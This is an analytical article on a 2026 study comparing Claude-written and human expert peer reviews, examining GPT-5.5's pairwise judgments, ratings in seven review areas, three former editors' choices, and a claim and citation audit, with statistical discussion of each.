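EconoTimes reports that GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in both orders in 132 of the 134 pairs. In the other two, its choice changed with the order, so each review was chosen once. The AI reviews therefore received 266 of the 268 individual choices. Leaving out the two split pairs barely changes the win rate.

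The two undecided pairs were probably those in which the reviews were closest in quality. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey that covers AI judges, reports that position bias is strongest when two texts are of similar quality. GPT-5.5 may have had a general bias toward the review shown first or the one shown second, but in the other 132 pairs its preference for the AI review was stronger.

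The small number of reversals also gives a rough estimate of how often GPT-5.5 randomly chose the review it didn't prefer. If it preferred the AI review in every pair, and each choice had the same independent chance of error, two reversals in 134 pairs would suggest an error rate of about 0.75% per choice. Two errors in the same pair, which would make the human review win, would then happen less than once in 10,000 pairs. This calculation covers only random errors, not a consistent bias.

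The paper is inconsistent about the number of AI wins. According to EconoTimes, the paper's main text and one table give 132 wins in 132 decided pairs, but the summary chart appears to show 134 out of 134. Both figures are in the 28 October revision, which does not explain the difference.

There may be an innocent explanation. According to the chart's caption, which Turner reproduces from the first version, the chart summarizes 134 pairs and gives the percentage in which the AI review ranks higher. Someone drawing the chart could have correctly entered 100% for the decided pairs and then labeled it with the total number of pairs. The chart could also come from an earlier run of the test in which no pair was undecided. Only King and Worthington can confirm whether either explanation is right.

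The count of 132 is better to use because the paper explains what happened to the other two pairs. Turner's statement that GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review "every time" matches the chart but is slightly too strong if the text is correct. The discrepancy is a minor flaw in the paper and barely affects the finding, since the AI review won either 98.5% or 100% of pairs and the human review won none.

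### The repeat with the manuscript

For this comparison, GPT-5.5 received only the two reviews, without the manuscript. It could assess whether a review was specific, covered the main parts of the paper and gave advice clear enough to follow, but not whether the criticisms were true. For example, a reviewer might criticize a survey for having only 200 respondents when the manuscript reports 2,000. To GPT-5.5, that criticism would look as good as a correct one, and perhaps better than a vague remark about the sample.

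The judge's lack of access to the manuscript is a serious limitation in a test of expert reviews, because much of an expert's value lies in being right about the paper. A reviewer who sees that one assumption undermines the whole argument might write a short report about that assumption. A judge who hasn't seen the manuscript could find a long list of plausible but minor complaints more useful than that report.

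King and Worthington therefore repeated the comparison and also gave GPT-5.5 the full manuscript. Dolan reports that the AI review won at least 132 of the 134 pairs. GPT-5.5 again never preferred the human review in both orders.

The repeat makes it much less likely that Claude won by making impressive claims that the manuscript contradicted. If many of its criticisms had been plainly false, GPT-5.5 should have noticed at least some of them and switched to the human review in a few pairs. But GPT-5.5 may not have checked every sentence against the manuscript. It had to give one overall verdict, which it could have reached mostly from the reviews, as before. The claim audit is a better test of accuracy because it assessed the reviews' statements one at a time.

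Supplying the manuscript also does little to answer an objection that the computational biologist Heng Li raises in *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026). Li points to earlier criticism of using one AI to judge another's reviews, on the grounds that "AIs think alike." This differs from the worry about writing style, because two models could agree on what matters in a paper even if they wrote quite differently.

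Suppose Claude's review recommends another statistical test, while the human expert says that the theory needs rethinking. If GPT-5.5 would have recommended the same test, it may rate Claude's review as more perceptive simply because of that agreement. Reading the manuscript could strengthen this effect, since GPT-5.5 would then have its own assessment to compare with the reviews. Claude and GPT-5.5 come from different companies, but both learned from huge collections of text that probably overlap heavily.

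Li's objection is plausible, but it does not show that GPT-5.5 was wrong, because two good reviewers will also tend to agree about a paper's main problems. According to *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. But that study compared chatbot answers, which are usually easier to assess than expert comments on an unpublished paper. Only people who know the subject can settle whether GPT-5.5 was right about these reviews, and the rapidPeer study's three former editors provide a limited check of that kind.

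### How to read a win rate near 100%

A win rate shows how consistently one review beats the other, but not by how much. Suppose the AI review's lead over the human review varies from pair to pair in a bell curve, with an average of *m* and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of *s*. The share of pairs that the AI review wins then depends only on the ratio *m*/*s*. If the ratio is 2, the AI review wins about 98% of pairs, whether its average lead is 0.2 points with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 3 points with a standard deviation of 1.5. The difference between the reviews would be obvious to an author only in the second case.

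The AI reviews' near-perfect win rate shows that their lead in GPT-5.5's comparisons was large relative to how much it varied between manuscripts. Only GPT-5.5's separate ratings show that the lead was also large in itself, with averages of 8.7 out of 10 for the AI reviews and 6.0 for the human ones.

Dolan notes that King and Worthington reported their headline results descriptively, as percentages and averages. Human reviews might still win occasionally, even though none did in the study. If they won 2.2% of such comparisons in the long run, a set of 134 independent pairs would contain no human win about one time in 20, so by the usual 95% standard the result is compatible with a true human win rate of up to about 2.2%.

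The pairs are not quite independent, because ten of the AI reviews each appear in two pairs, and an unusually good one would probably win both. Counting each manuscript once leaves 124 cases and raises the upper limit only from 2.2% to 2.4%. Some experts may also have reviewed more than one manuscript, since rapidPeer offers good reviewers more work, and this would make the pairs slightly less independent.

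A bigger limitation is that GPT-5.5 judged all 134 pairs, and adding more manuscripts would not correct any consistent bias in its choices. The 2.4% limit therefore applies only to how often GPT-5.5 would prefer a human review of a similar manuscript. A panel of specialists might prefer the human review far more often.

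## GPT-5.5's rankings and ratings in seven review areas

King and Worthington also had GPT-5.5 compare the reviews in seven areas, because its choice between two whole reviews doesn't show what made one better. Claude's review might have criticized the argument more sharply, or only listed more missing literature. In each area, GPT-5.5 chose the better review and rated both from 0 to 10. Claude's tuned reviews came out ahead in all seven, but their lead varied a great deal, and part of it came from human reviewers who wrote nothing about an area.

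### The seven areas

The table describes each area based on the ordinary meaning of its name and gives an example comment. The comments are invented and all concern an imaginary paper claiming that free school lunches raised test scores.

| Area | What the comment is about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and idea | The question and the proposed explanation | Lunches may have raised scores by improving attendance, not concentration. |
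| Methods | How the researcher got the result | Schools chose whether to join, so compare each school's scores before and after it joined. |
| Weaknesses | Problems that threaten the conclusion | The same districts began a new reading program that year, which could explain the whole gain. |
| Framing | How the paper presents its contribution | The introduction promises a paper about child poverty, but the results are about test scores. |
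| Communication | Clarity and organization | "Participating school" means one thing in section 2 and another in section 4. |
| Figures and tables | Charts, tables and their labels | The chart's axis starts at 60, which makes a two-point gain look enormous. |
| Sources | Earlier research the paper should use | An earlier study of school breakfasts found no effect, and the paper should discuss it. |

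The areas overlap, so one good comment may help a review in two of them. For example, a reviewer could easily make the point about the reading program as a comment on methods, since a better comparison group would address it. Claude's seven wins are therefore not seven independent pieces of evidence. But GPT-5.5 did not just repeat its overall rating in every area. It gave the human reviews an average of 6.0 overall and only 2.95 for figures and tables.

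### Which areas applied to each manuscript

GPT-5.5 first identified which of the seven areas applied to each manuscript, since some papers, such as purely theoretical essays, have no figures or tables for reviewers to discuss. King and Worthington fixed this list once per manuscript, using only the manuscript itself, and GPT-5.5 then evaluated both reviews on those areas.

The list of relevant areas was based on the manuscript alone and fixed before the comparison, so the content of the reviews could not influence which areas were on it. If GPT-5.5 had chosen the areas after reading the reviews, it might have counted figures as relevant because Claude had five comments about them, or dropped an area that only the human reviewer had discussed. Where a manuscript had two human reviews, GPT-5.5 used the same list for both.

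The step was still fairly crude. An area either applied or it didn't, so a paper with one small table presumably counted for figures and tables as much as a paper with 20 charts. The step also established only that a paper had figures, not that they had problems. An expert who saw clear, well-labeled charts and didn't comment on them would have had no remarks about figures to compare.

The number of pairs behind each percentage may also differ by area. For instance, if 110 of the 134 pairs involved a manuscript with figures or tables, a 99% win rate in that area would mean that Claude failed to win only one of those 110.

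### Results for the tuned reviews

新智元 reports that Claude's tuned reviews, written with web search and a prompt designed for an AI reviewer, won 100% of the comparisons on weaknesses, methods and sources. They won 99% on figures and tables and 92% on each of the other three areas: theory and idea, framing, and communication. Another Chinese news report, 字母榜's *陶哲轩尴尬了，哈佛研究显示AI审稿比专家强* (2026), also reports 100% for the first three areas and more than 90% for theory, framing and communication.

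These figures fit what King and Worthington have published, with one apparent exception. King's website says the paper's main chart shows the AI review ahead in 87% to 100% of pairs "overall and in every review area," but no area in 新智元's report is below 92%. The 87% almost certainly comes from the three former editors, who chose the AI review in 26 of 30 pairs. The chart's caption, which Turner reproduces, says the chart includes their overall choices.

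In the areas where Claude won 92% of pairs, the other 8% would be about 11 pairs if the area applied to all 134. GPT-5.5 may have switched its choice in some of these when the order was reversed, and chosen the human review in both orders in others. Any wins the experts had against the tuned reviews were therefore mostly in these three areas.

The difference between a 92% and a 100% win rate for Claude depends on only a handful of pairs in each area, so it is weak evidence of what experts do best. Experts' feel for the field, such as their sense of whether an idea is interesting or how to present it to other researchers, could explain why they did better in theory and framing. It doesn't explain why Claude's win rate was also 92% in communication, where a language model should easily spot a confusing paragraph or an undefined term.

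The ratings varied much more. According to 新智元, Claude's reviews averaged 8.7 overall and the human reviews averaged 6.0. The gap was larger for sources (9.55 and 4.73) and for figures and tables (7.57 and 2.95), at more than 4.6 points in each area. King's website confirms that the AI reviews had higher ratings in every area, but its description of the chart does not give the averages.

Those two areas may account for a good part of the overall lead. If the overall ratings were simple averages of the seven areas, the other five would have averaged about 8.8 for Claude and 6.9 for the human reviewers, a lead of 1.9 points rather than 2.7. That is still a clear lead, but the overall figure would be less impressive to an author who cared mainly about theory and methods.

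GPT-5.5 rated Claude's comments on figures and tables more than a point below Claude's overall average, so by GPT-5.5's standards Claude was not especially good in this area. The gap between Claude and the human reviewers was so wide because the human rating was extremely low.

### Missing comments and worse comments

A low rating for figures and tables could mean that the experts' comments about them were poor, or that many experts made none. 新智元 reports that quite a few human reviews did not mention figures.

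If half the human reviews didn't discuss figures and GPT-5.5 gave each of those a zero, the other half would have had to average 5.9 to produce the overall 2.95. That is almost exactly the human reviews' average for the whole review. In that case, the experts who discussed figures did so about as well as they did everything else, and the zeros would explain the low average.

Reviews that omitted figures cannot explain the whole gap, however. If those reviews received zeros, about 61% of the human reviews would have had to omit figures for the rest to match Claude's average of 7.57. But the remaining 39% would then have been as good as Claude's on average and should have won a fair number of comparisons, while Claude won 99%. If GPT-5.5 gave reviews that omitted figures 2 points instead of zero, the average for the rest would be lower. It would be only 3.9 if half the reviews omitted figures.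 It seems likely that many experts left figures out and that most of those who discussed them wrote less useful comments than Claude did.

Omission is a much less plausible explanation for the results in methods and weaknesses, because an expert could hardly write two pages of advice on a paper without mentioning its methods or problems. Claude won every comparison in these two areas, presumably against actual comments, either because its own were better or because it made more of them. These results are therefore more impressive than the one for figures, even though the gap in ratings was wider for figures.

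It is debatable whether GPT-5.5 should have marked a reviewer down for leaving an area out. The best argument for doing so is that rapidPeer asks its reviewers to be comprehensive. A reviewer who ignores a misleading chart doesn't help the author fix it, however good the rest of the review is. The ratings are meant to compare how useful the reviews are to authors, and on that view an omission should lower the reviewer's rating.

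King and Worthington write that the guidelines "suggest a wide range of ways for reviewers to help," which sounds as if reviewers can choose among them rather than having to cover them all. Authors can also tell rapidPeer which sections need the most attention. If an author was worried about the theory, a reviewer who spent both pages on it may have done exactly what the author wanted. If the figures were fine, a reviewer who didn't mention them made the right decision, or at worst left out some praise.

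Marking down reviews that skip an area also rewards reviewers for commenting on every area, even when the comment isn't useful. King and Worthington know that AI reviewers can overdo this, and 字母榜 retells their joke that an AI might accept that 2 + 2 = 4 but complain that the author had not defined the plus sign. Such a comment would take up the author's time, but it might win the comparison in an area where the human reviewer wrote nothing.

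A rating of 2.95 is therefore a reasonable measure of how much the average expert helped with figures, but it is weak evidence of how well experts judge figures when they try. King and Worthington could separate the two without collecting new data by counting the reviews that didn't address each area and then comparing the ratings of the rest.

### The matched reviews

According to 字母榜, Claude's reviews were chosen as better overall in all 134 pairs, even in the matched condition, which allowed no web access. The tuned reviews won 132 pairs.

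| Result for Claude's reviews | Matched | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs won overall | 134 of 134 | 132 of 134 |
| Win rate on sources | 62% | 100% |
| Average overall rating | About 8.1 to 8.2 | 8.7 |

The two extra wins do not mean that the matched reviews were better, because the difference is trivial and both sets won almost every pair. The matched count does offer another possible explanation for the 134 wins in the paper's main chart, which EconoTimes found to conflict with the text. The chart may show the matched result for the overall choice, or someone may have copied that number into it by mistake.

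The ratings show more clearly how much the tuning helped. 新智元 reports that Claude's reviews without web access averaged 8.2 on manuscripts from 2022 or earlier and 8.1 on those from 2025 and 2026. If the ratings were similar for manuscripts from the years in between, the matched reviews led the human reviews' 6.0 by a little over two points. The special prompt and web search together added only about half a point, so roughly four-fifths of Claude's lead in the tuned condition was there without them.

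The exception was sources, on which Claude won only 62% of the comparisons in the matched condition, according to both Chinese reports. If that is a share of all 134 pairs, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so Claude was probably ahead, but not by much. The experts' reviews were the same in both conditions, so the rise to 100% in the other condition must have come from changes in Claude's reviews.

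Sources were the experts' best area against Claude without web search, which makes sense because someone who has worked on a subject for 20 years knows which papers matter and which ones an author has missed. Claude had probably read far more in training, but it had to recall exact titles and authors from memory, which language models do unreliably. Once Claude could search, the experts lost this advantage. But literature newer than the manuscripts could have inflated the tuned reviews' 9.55 on sources more than any of their other ratings.

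Claude did not win on sources in about 38% of the pairs, or around 50 of them, yet GPT-5.5 preferred its review overall in every one. Claude's overall wins therefore did not depend on having better sources. A university that used AI reviews without letting the model search the web, perhaps to protect confidential drafts, would lose a lot on sources but apparently not much in the other areas.

### Who drew up the areas

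Erz reports that critics who read the paper's appendix object that a language model generated the areas and that King and Worthington did not check them against areas drawn up by people. If so, a language model produced the standard for a good review, and another model, or perhaps the same one, then evaluated the reviews against it.

Dolan instead calls them "rapidPeer evaluation areas," which suggests that they came from the service's own guidelines. Both descriptions could be accurate. By 新智元's count the guidelines have 13 items, so someone had to reduce them to seven areas, and King and Worthington may have had a language model do it. That would weaken the objection, because the model would only have grouped instructions that people wrote for human reviewers.

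The critics may also have confused choosing which areas applied to each manuscript with creating the list of areas. King and Worthington say that an AI did the choosing. Their description of that step is the same in both versions of the paper and does not say who named the seven areas or how.

Erz also points out the lack of an agreement statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two raters agree beyond what is expected by chance. Kappa is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. For example, if a person and a language model each sorted the same review comments into the seven areas, used all the areas equally often and agreed on 85% of the comments, they would be expected to agree on about 14% by chance. Kappa would then be 0.83, which most researchers would consider high.

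This would be worth knowing but would not fully answer the objection. A high kappa would show that people and the model understand the seven areas in the same way, but they could still be the wrong areas. A more direct check would be to ask several experienced editors what they look for in a review, without showing them the seven areas, and then compare their lists with those areas.

When the model chose the seven areas, it might have given too much importance to minor things, for example by treating figures and tables as equal to theory. That kind of error would not change who won. Claude's average rating was higher in every area, so any weighted average of the seven would still put Claude ahead.

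A missing area would be a more serious problem, and none of the seven is obviously about whether the author could carry out the advice. A suggestion to run another survey may be excellent in principle but useless to a graduate student with no money and little time. An experienced researcher might be better than Claude at knowing what is realistic, and comparisons in these seven areas could easily miss that advantage. The choice of areas might also have affected the overall result, since King and Worthington write that GPT-5.5 evaluated both reviews "on only that set of topics."

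King and Worthington's best answer is that people also judged the reviews. Erz acknowledges that they had experts double-check the findings, and those experts, the three former editors, mostly preferred Claude's reviews too. But the chart shows only the editors' overall choices, which support the general result but don't show whether the editors would have agreed with GPT-5.5 about methods or framing.

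Turner quotes Bloom, the journal editor who had called for such an experiment, as proposing that researchers and editors from different fields compare human and AI reviews "across a range of dimensions." King and Worthington had GPT-5.5 make that comparison instead. Having a few specialists judge even 20 pairs area by area would show whether people also find Claude's comments on theory and methods better, or whether they prefer its reviews mainly for their thoroughness.

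## The judgments of three former journal editors

Only one part of the study had people choose which review was better. King and Worthington knew that AI judges may favor AI reviews, so they also had three former editors of major journals judge ten pairs each. The editors chose the AI review in 26 of their 30 judgments.

### How the test worked

According to Dolan, each editor worked independently in a web interface that showed two reviews side by side without their writers' names. Turner adds that the editors did not know that one review in each pair came from an AI model. This is better than ordinary blinding, because a judge who knows that one text is by an AI may try to spot it and then vote for or against it. An editor in 2026 might still have suspected that an AI was involved. If any did, and disliked AI writing on principle, Claude would have won fewer judgments than its reviews deserved.

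The editors read only the reviews, not the manuscripts. GPT-5.5 had also made its main overall choice "from the reviews alone," as King and Worthington put it, so its task was much the same as the editors'.

新智元 reports that one editor chose the AI review in all ten pairs. The other two therefore chose it 16 times out of 20 and a human review four times, so each editor preferred the AI review in at least six of the ten pairs.

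Unlike GPT-5.5, the editors made only one choice per pair, so some of the four human wins and some of the 26 AI wins may have been near ties that the editors would have decided differently on another day.

### Whether all three saw the same ten pairs

Dolan and EconoTimes say each editor judged ten randomly selected pairs. This could mean all three editors judged the same ten pairs or each judged a separate set.

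The agreement figures are strong evidence that all three editors judged the same ten pairs. 新智元 reports that the editors agreed with each other 80% of the time, which can only be calculated from pairs that more than one editor judged. If each editor had received a separate random ten of the 134 pairs, any two editors would have shared an average of 0.75 pairs (10 × 10 / 134). That would have given about two comparisons across all three editors, and a rate of exactly 80% requires at least five.

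The figure would fit well if all three editors judged the same ten pairs. One editor never chose a human review, so at most two editors can have chosen the human review in any one pair. The four choices of a human review would then be spread over two, three or four pairs.

| Where the four human choices fell | Average agreement between two editors | Pairs on which all three agreed |
|---|---|---|
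| Four different pairs | 73% | 6 of 10 |
| Three pairs, with two editors agreeing on one of them | 80% | 7 of 10 |
| Two pairs, with two editors agreeing on both | 87% | 8 of 10 |

The reported 80% matches the middle row if it is the average agreement between two editors, and the bottom row if it is the share of pairs on which all three agreed. The middle row is more likely, because the 87% agreement with GPT-5.5 is also between two judges at a time. The figure could also be 80% if the editors judged only some of the same pairs, but that would be an odd way to run such a small test.

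### How precise 26 out of 30 is

The editors chose the AI review 26 times out of 30. The exact binomial 95% interval runs from about 69% to 96%, which is the range of long-run rates reasonably compatible with that result. If editors chose by flipping a coin, the chance of their choosing the AI review at least 26 times out of 30 would be about 3 in 100,000.

The calculation treats the 30 judgments as independent, but they are not if the editors all judged the same ten pairs. If Claude happened to write an exceptionally good review of one manuscript, all three editors would probably choose it, and the AI would get three wins from one review. So 30 judgments of ten shared pairs contain less information than 30 judgments of different pairs.

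With three editors per pair, the 30 judgments carry about as much information as 30/(1 + 2*ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between two editors' judgments of the same pair. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 30 judgments are equivalent to 15 independent ones, and the interval for 13 out of 15 is about 60% to 98%. If the editors always agreed, the 30 judgments would be equivalent to ten.

A cruder method is to count each pair once and go by the majority. In the middle row of the table, most of the editors preferred the AI review in nine of the ten pairs, which gives an interval from about 55%, still slightly in the AI's favor, to nearly 100%.

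Ten manuscripts are also too few to represent every kind of research in the corpus. If 5% of the manuscripts were qualitative, for instance, a random sample of ten would include none about 60% of the time.

The small number of editors is a separate problem. An editor who likes long, orderly reports will probably like them in all ten pairs, so giving the same three editors more pairs would not show what other editors prefer. One editor chose the AI review every time, the other two chose it 80% of the time on average, and a fourth might have chosen it only half the time.

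### What the agreement figures mean

Agreement was 80% among the editors and 87% between the editors and GPT-5.5. 新智元 concludes that the editors' views were closer to the AI judge's than to each other's. The arithmetic is right, but we can learn almost nothing from the comparison about how GPT-5.5 judges reviews.

GPT-5.5 chose the AI review in 132 of the 134 pairs and was undecided in the other two. If the editors' ten pairs were drawn at random, there is about an 86% chance that they included neither undecided pair and that GPT-5.5 therefore chose the AI review in all ten. In that case, GPT-5.5 agreed with an editor whenever the editor chose the AI review, which happened in 26 of 30 judgments, or 86.7%. The 87% agreement is almost certainly the editors' main result restated. A program that always picked Claude's review without reading either one would have agreed with the editors just as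 often.

The editors' reported agreement was 80%, but they would have agreed almost as often with no shared sense of which particular human reviews were good. If two editors each choose the AI review with probability *p*, independently of each other, they agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is about 77% for *p* = 0.867.

The same formula explains why the editors agreed more with GPT-5.5 than with each other. Their expected agreement with a judge that always chooses the AI review is *p*. That exceeds their expected agreement with each other by (1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), which is positive whenever *p* is between one half and one. Here the expected difference is about ten percentage points, so the reported gap of seven points is unsurprising.

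A version of Cohen's kappa for more than two judges comes to only about 0.13 for the editors. That would normally be a poor score, but it doesn't mean they were careless. When nearly every choice goes the same way, judges have little room to agree more often than chance would predict.

The low kappa does mean the test can't show whether editors reliably recognize the pairs in which the human did better. In the middle row of the table, only two editors ever chose a human review, and their choices overlapped on one pair. If each had picked two of the ten pairs at random, they would have overlapped on at least one about 38% of the time.

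If the bottom row is right, both editors chose the human review in the same two pairs, which would happen by chance only 1 time in 45. That would suggest that those two human reviews had some real merit that GPT-5.5 missed or gave too little weight. A list of the 30 choices would show which row is right.

### Judging a review without the manuscript

Li reasonably objects that the editors could not truly evaluate the reviews' scientific depth without reading the papers as closely as the authors or dedicated reviewers do. For example, a paper might claim that a job training program raised wages. One review makes a dozen sensible comments about the statistics and the writing, while another says that the author dropped everyone who quit the program. An editor can see that this would ruin the comparison, but has to check the manuscript to find out whether it happened.

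Journal editors make similar judgments at work, often about papers they have read less carefully than the reviewers have, but they normally have the manuscript and can look up a doubtful point. They may also have another report on the same paper, and if two reviewers independently complain about the missing participants, the editor has more reason to believe them. In this test the editors could compare the two reviews with each other but could not check either against the paper.

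King and Worthington posted both versions of their paper before Li's post of 31 October, so neither is a reply to it. The claim audit and GPT-5.5's repeat of the comparison partly answer Li, but an AI model did most of the reading in both. GPT-5.5 compared whole reviews using the full manuscripts, which the human judges did not have. A comparison by people who had read the manuscripts would answer Li, but King and Worthington did not run one. Li does cite a handful of other studies in which authors or reviewers were the judges.

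The editors also didn't have to do the work that a review creates. Li recalls seeing an AI produce more than 30 bullet points on a paper that Li was reviewing, and worries about authors who must answer every one. A long list may look thorough to an editor who doesn't have to respond to it. This matters less for rapidPeer than for a journal, because authors who use rapidPeer can ignore advice they find useless. On the other hand, editors have no reason to prefer the review that asks for less work, whereas Li acknowledges that authors may be tempted to do so when they are the judges.

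### Judging papers outside one's field

Erz reports a related criticism from other commentators, who see strong signs that the editors were not experts in the papers' subjects and may have lacked the context to compare the reviews properly. The critics are probably right about the editors' expertise, because rapidPeer takes papers from across the social sciences and all three editors judged the same ten randomly chosen pairs. Matching each pair to an editor in the right field would have required more editors or a less random choice of pairs.

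It is harder to say how much this changed the result. An outsider may overlook a brief remark about a problem that a specialist knows has undermined several earlier papers, or be impressed by a concern that the field settled years ago. Both mistakes would tend to favor Claude if its advantage was breadth and clarity and the human expert's was inside knowledge. But specialists might equally have noticed good points in Claude's reviews that the editors missed.

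Erz credits King and Worthington with discussing many of their study's limitations "faithfully and comprehensively." King and Worthington also never relied on the editors alone, but used them to check the AI judge. Former editors are well qualified to say which of two reports looks more useful, though less qualified to say which is right about the paper.

### What the editors add to GPT-5.5's verdict

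The editors chose the AI review far more than half the time, which makes it very unlikely that GPT-5.5 preferred Claude's reviews only because of a bias peculiar to language models. If GPT-5.5 had preferred them mainly because it favors AI-written prose, or because the two models judge manuscripts alike, people without those tendencies should have chosen the AI review about half the time.

The test is much weaker against biases that people and language models share, because editors can also be impressed by length, polish and a confident tone. King and Worthington tested length and style separately, but they used GPT-5.5 as the judge, so those tests don't show whether the editors would still have preferred Claude's reviews to human ones of the same length or in the same style.

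The editors' results also suggest that GPT-5.5's choices made the comparison look more one-sided than it was. GPT-5.5 chose the human review in two of 268 individual judgments (less than 1%), while the editors did so in four of 30 (13%). It is not surprising that some human reviews won, since the former editors whom King and Worthington consulted informally had rated them among the best they had seen.

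A better human test might not require much new reading. Ten of the manuscripts had two human reviewers, each of whom had already read the whole paper and presumably knew the subject. King and Worthington could ask each of them to compare the other expert's review with Claude's, without saying which was which. That would yield up to 20 judgments from specialists. Some reviewers would need to reread a paper they last saw years ago, and reviewers might favor whichever review agreed with their own.

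## Checking the reviews' claims and citations

A review can be clear and thorough but wrong about the paper. The three editors could not have caught such errors because they never saw the manuscripts, and GPT-5.5 also made its main choices without access to them. King and Worthington therefore ran a claim audit, which checked the reviews' statements about each manuscript against the manuscript.

In the audit, the human experts made errors at nearly three times Claude's rate. This may be surprising, since language models are known for stating false things with confidence. Dolan mentions an analysis of AI-written research summaries in which chatbots frequently overgeneralized scientific findings compared with human experts, and newer models produced up to 73% more broad generalizations. Summarizing a paper is a different task from reviewing one, but both require understanding it correctly.

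### How the audit worked

The audit covered the human reviews and Claude's matched reviews, which Claude wrote using the human reviewers' guidelines and without web access. According to 新智元, the researchers split each review into separate statements about the manuscript and hid where each statement came from. A language model then checked each statement against the manuscript and decided whether it was wrong.

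Splitting the reviews gave the model narrow claims to check. For example, it can search the manuscript for a response rate to check the claim "The author does not report the response rate."

A statement counted as wrong only if the manuscript contained direct evidence against it. In 新智元's example, a reviewer complains that the author ran no robustness tests, although Section 5 reports them. Calling those tests too weak would have been an opinion, which the manuscript could not refute. EconoTimes reports that statements the model could not verify stayed in the totals but did not count as errors. A statement like "Most researchers have stopped using this measure" would probably be unverifiable, because a manuscript seldom contains the evidence to settle it.

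Under this strict standard, the errors the study counted should be fairly clear, but it also misses some mistakes. For example, a reviewer might write that a paper proves tutoring raises grades when the research covered only one school. That claim overgeneralizes, but the manuscript may contain no sentence that directly contradicts it.

Claude did not have the manuscripts' supplementary files, which the human reviewers could open. The standard also kept some of the resulting mistakes from counting as errors. If Claude complained that the survey questions were missing when they were in a supplementary file, the author would rightly call the complaint mistaken, but the audit would count it as an error only if the manuscript mentioned that file.

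### The error rates

| | Human reviews | Claude's matched reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments of statements | 956 | 1,039 |
| Judged wrong | 152 (15.9%) | 57 (5.5%) |
| Average number judged wrong per pair | 1.13 | 0.43 |
| Reviews with at least one wrong statement | 64.2% | 37.1% |

EconoTimes reports that the 1,039 assessments of statements in Claude's reviews cover only 959 distinct statements. The other 80 are almost certainly repeats from the ten manuscripts with two human reviews, because the model would have assessed Claude's review of each of these manuscripts twice. Ten reviews averaging eight statements each would account for all 80, and Claude's reviews averaged 7.7 statements overall.

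The 37.1% figure also fits this explanation. It equals 46 of Claude's 124 reviews, and no whole number out of 134 gives 37.1%, so it must count each AI review once. The repeated assessments make little difference to Claude's error rate. Even if all 57 errors were in different statements, the rate would be 57 out of 959, or 5.9%.

The difference between the two error rates, 10.4 percentage points, is too large to be due to chance. The margin of error is about 2.7 points if every statement is independent. Statements from the same review are not fully independent, since a reviewer who misunderstood the paper could make several related mistakes. Comparing whole reviews avoids most of this problem and gives a difference of 27 points, with a margin of error of about 12.

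Of the 134 human reviews, 86 (64.2%) contained at least one error, so a few careless experts cannot explain the result either. If every statement had the same 15.9% chance of being wrong, about 70% of reviews with seven statements would contain an error. The errors were therefore only slightly more concentrated than chance would produce.

A good reviewer who reads a 40-page manuscript on Monday and writes the review on Thursday may make such mistakes because they have forgotten a paragraph in Section 5. Claude had the entire text available while writing, and its maximum reasoning setting let it check criticisms before making them. The audit did not test this explanation, but if it is right, human reviewers could avoid many of these errors by searching the manuscript before saying that something is missing.

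"A third the rate" describes individual statements. The improvement is smaller for an author who receives one review, because the chance that it contains at least one false statement falls from about 64% to 37%. Most authors would spot the mistake quickly because they know their own paper, and it might show them which parts readers tend to overlook. A journal editor who has only skimmed the manuscript is more likely to believe the reviewer.

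Claude's error rate could also be low partly because it made easier statements. Many reviews begin by summarizing the paper, and an accurate summary adds several true statements that don't help the author. Unverifiable statements would also lower the rate, because they count in the total but never as errors. If each of Claude's reviews contained three statements of these kinds, its error rate among the rest would be about 9%. For that rate to reach the experts' 15.9%, around 680 of the 1,039 assessments would have to be of such statements, even if the human reviews contained none. These statements may therefore explain part of the gap, but are very unlikely to explain all of it.

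### How reliable the checking model was

Neither 新智元 nor EconoTimes names the model that checked the statements. GPT-5.5 is the most likely candidate because it did the main judging. The model's identity matters because a version of Claude that misread a table while writing a review could misread it again while checking that review, and so miss the error.

新智元 describes two tests the researchers ran on the checking model. In the first, people checked 90 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 87. The model had wrongly faulted Claude in the other three, so correcting them would slightly increase Claude's lead.

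These 90 verdicts were probably not a simple random sample. Only 57 of the audit's 1,995 verdicts went against Claude, so a random 90 would include two or three of those on average, and finding three mistaken ones would be strange. More likely, the researchers deliberately included many statements that the model had judged to be wrong. That would be sensible, because those verdicts determine the error rates, but the hand check would then give less information about errors the model missed.

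The hand check also addresses a possible unfairness to the human reviewers. Experts often write loosely, and "there is no theory here" may only mean that the theory is thin. A model that took the remark literally would mark it wrong if the paper had a section titled "Theory." If this had happened often, some of the disagreements between the model and the hand check should have involved human reviewers, but none did. However, the people doing the check may have read the statements just as literally.

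For the second test, the researchers planted 258 false statements in the reviews, each made by changing a few words to reverse the meaning. For example, they might have changed "the effect was larger for women" to "the effect was smaller for women." The model caught all 258 and rejected none of 258 true statements. The audit covered 258 reviews (134 human and 124 AI), which suggests the researchers planted one false statement in each.

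A perfect score on 258 statements is compatible with a long-run miss rate of up to about 1.2%, but that limit applies only to errors of this kind. A reversed sentence is relatively easy to catch because it contradicts the manuscript. The model probably missed more of the subtler mistakes that occur in real reviews, as when a reviewer correctly reports that the author ran a test but misunderstands what it was testing. But the difference between Claude and the experts would disappear only if the model had missed about 108 errors in Claude's statements and none in the human reviews.

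The audit did not cover the tuned reviews, so there is no comparable error rate for them. Their prompt included an instruction to read the manuscript thoroughly, which might have reduced Claude's errors. Web search could have introduced new ones, for instance if Claude found the published version of a paper and attributed something in it to the draft.

### The citation check

The tuned reviews included 651 references with a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give an article, or an equivalent number for a preprint. That is an average of about five per review. According to 新智元, the researchers looked up all 651 in databases and found that none was invented.

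The result is excellent, though less surprising because the tuned prompt barred Claude from citing from memory. The check shows that Claude followed this rule, at least for references with identifiers. It did not measure how often Claude invents references without web access, when the problem is most likely, so a journal that turned off web search would need to test this separately.

Other researchers have built the same protection into software. *No. 034*, an issue of a newsletter about AI in science (Torres, 2026), describes PaperRaven, Aaron Clauset's tool for compiling reading lists. A language model proposes each article, and ordinary code then looks up its DOI in two large databases and rejects any article it cannot confirm. A journal could run a similar check on every review, AI or human, before sending it to the author.

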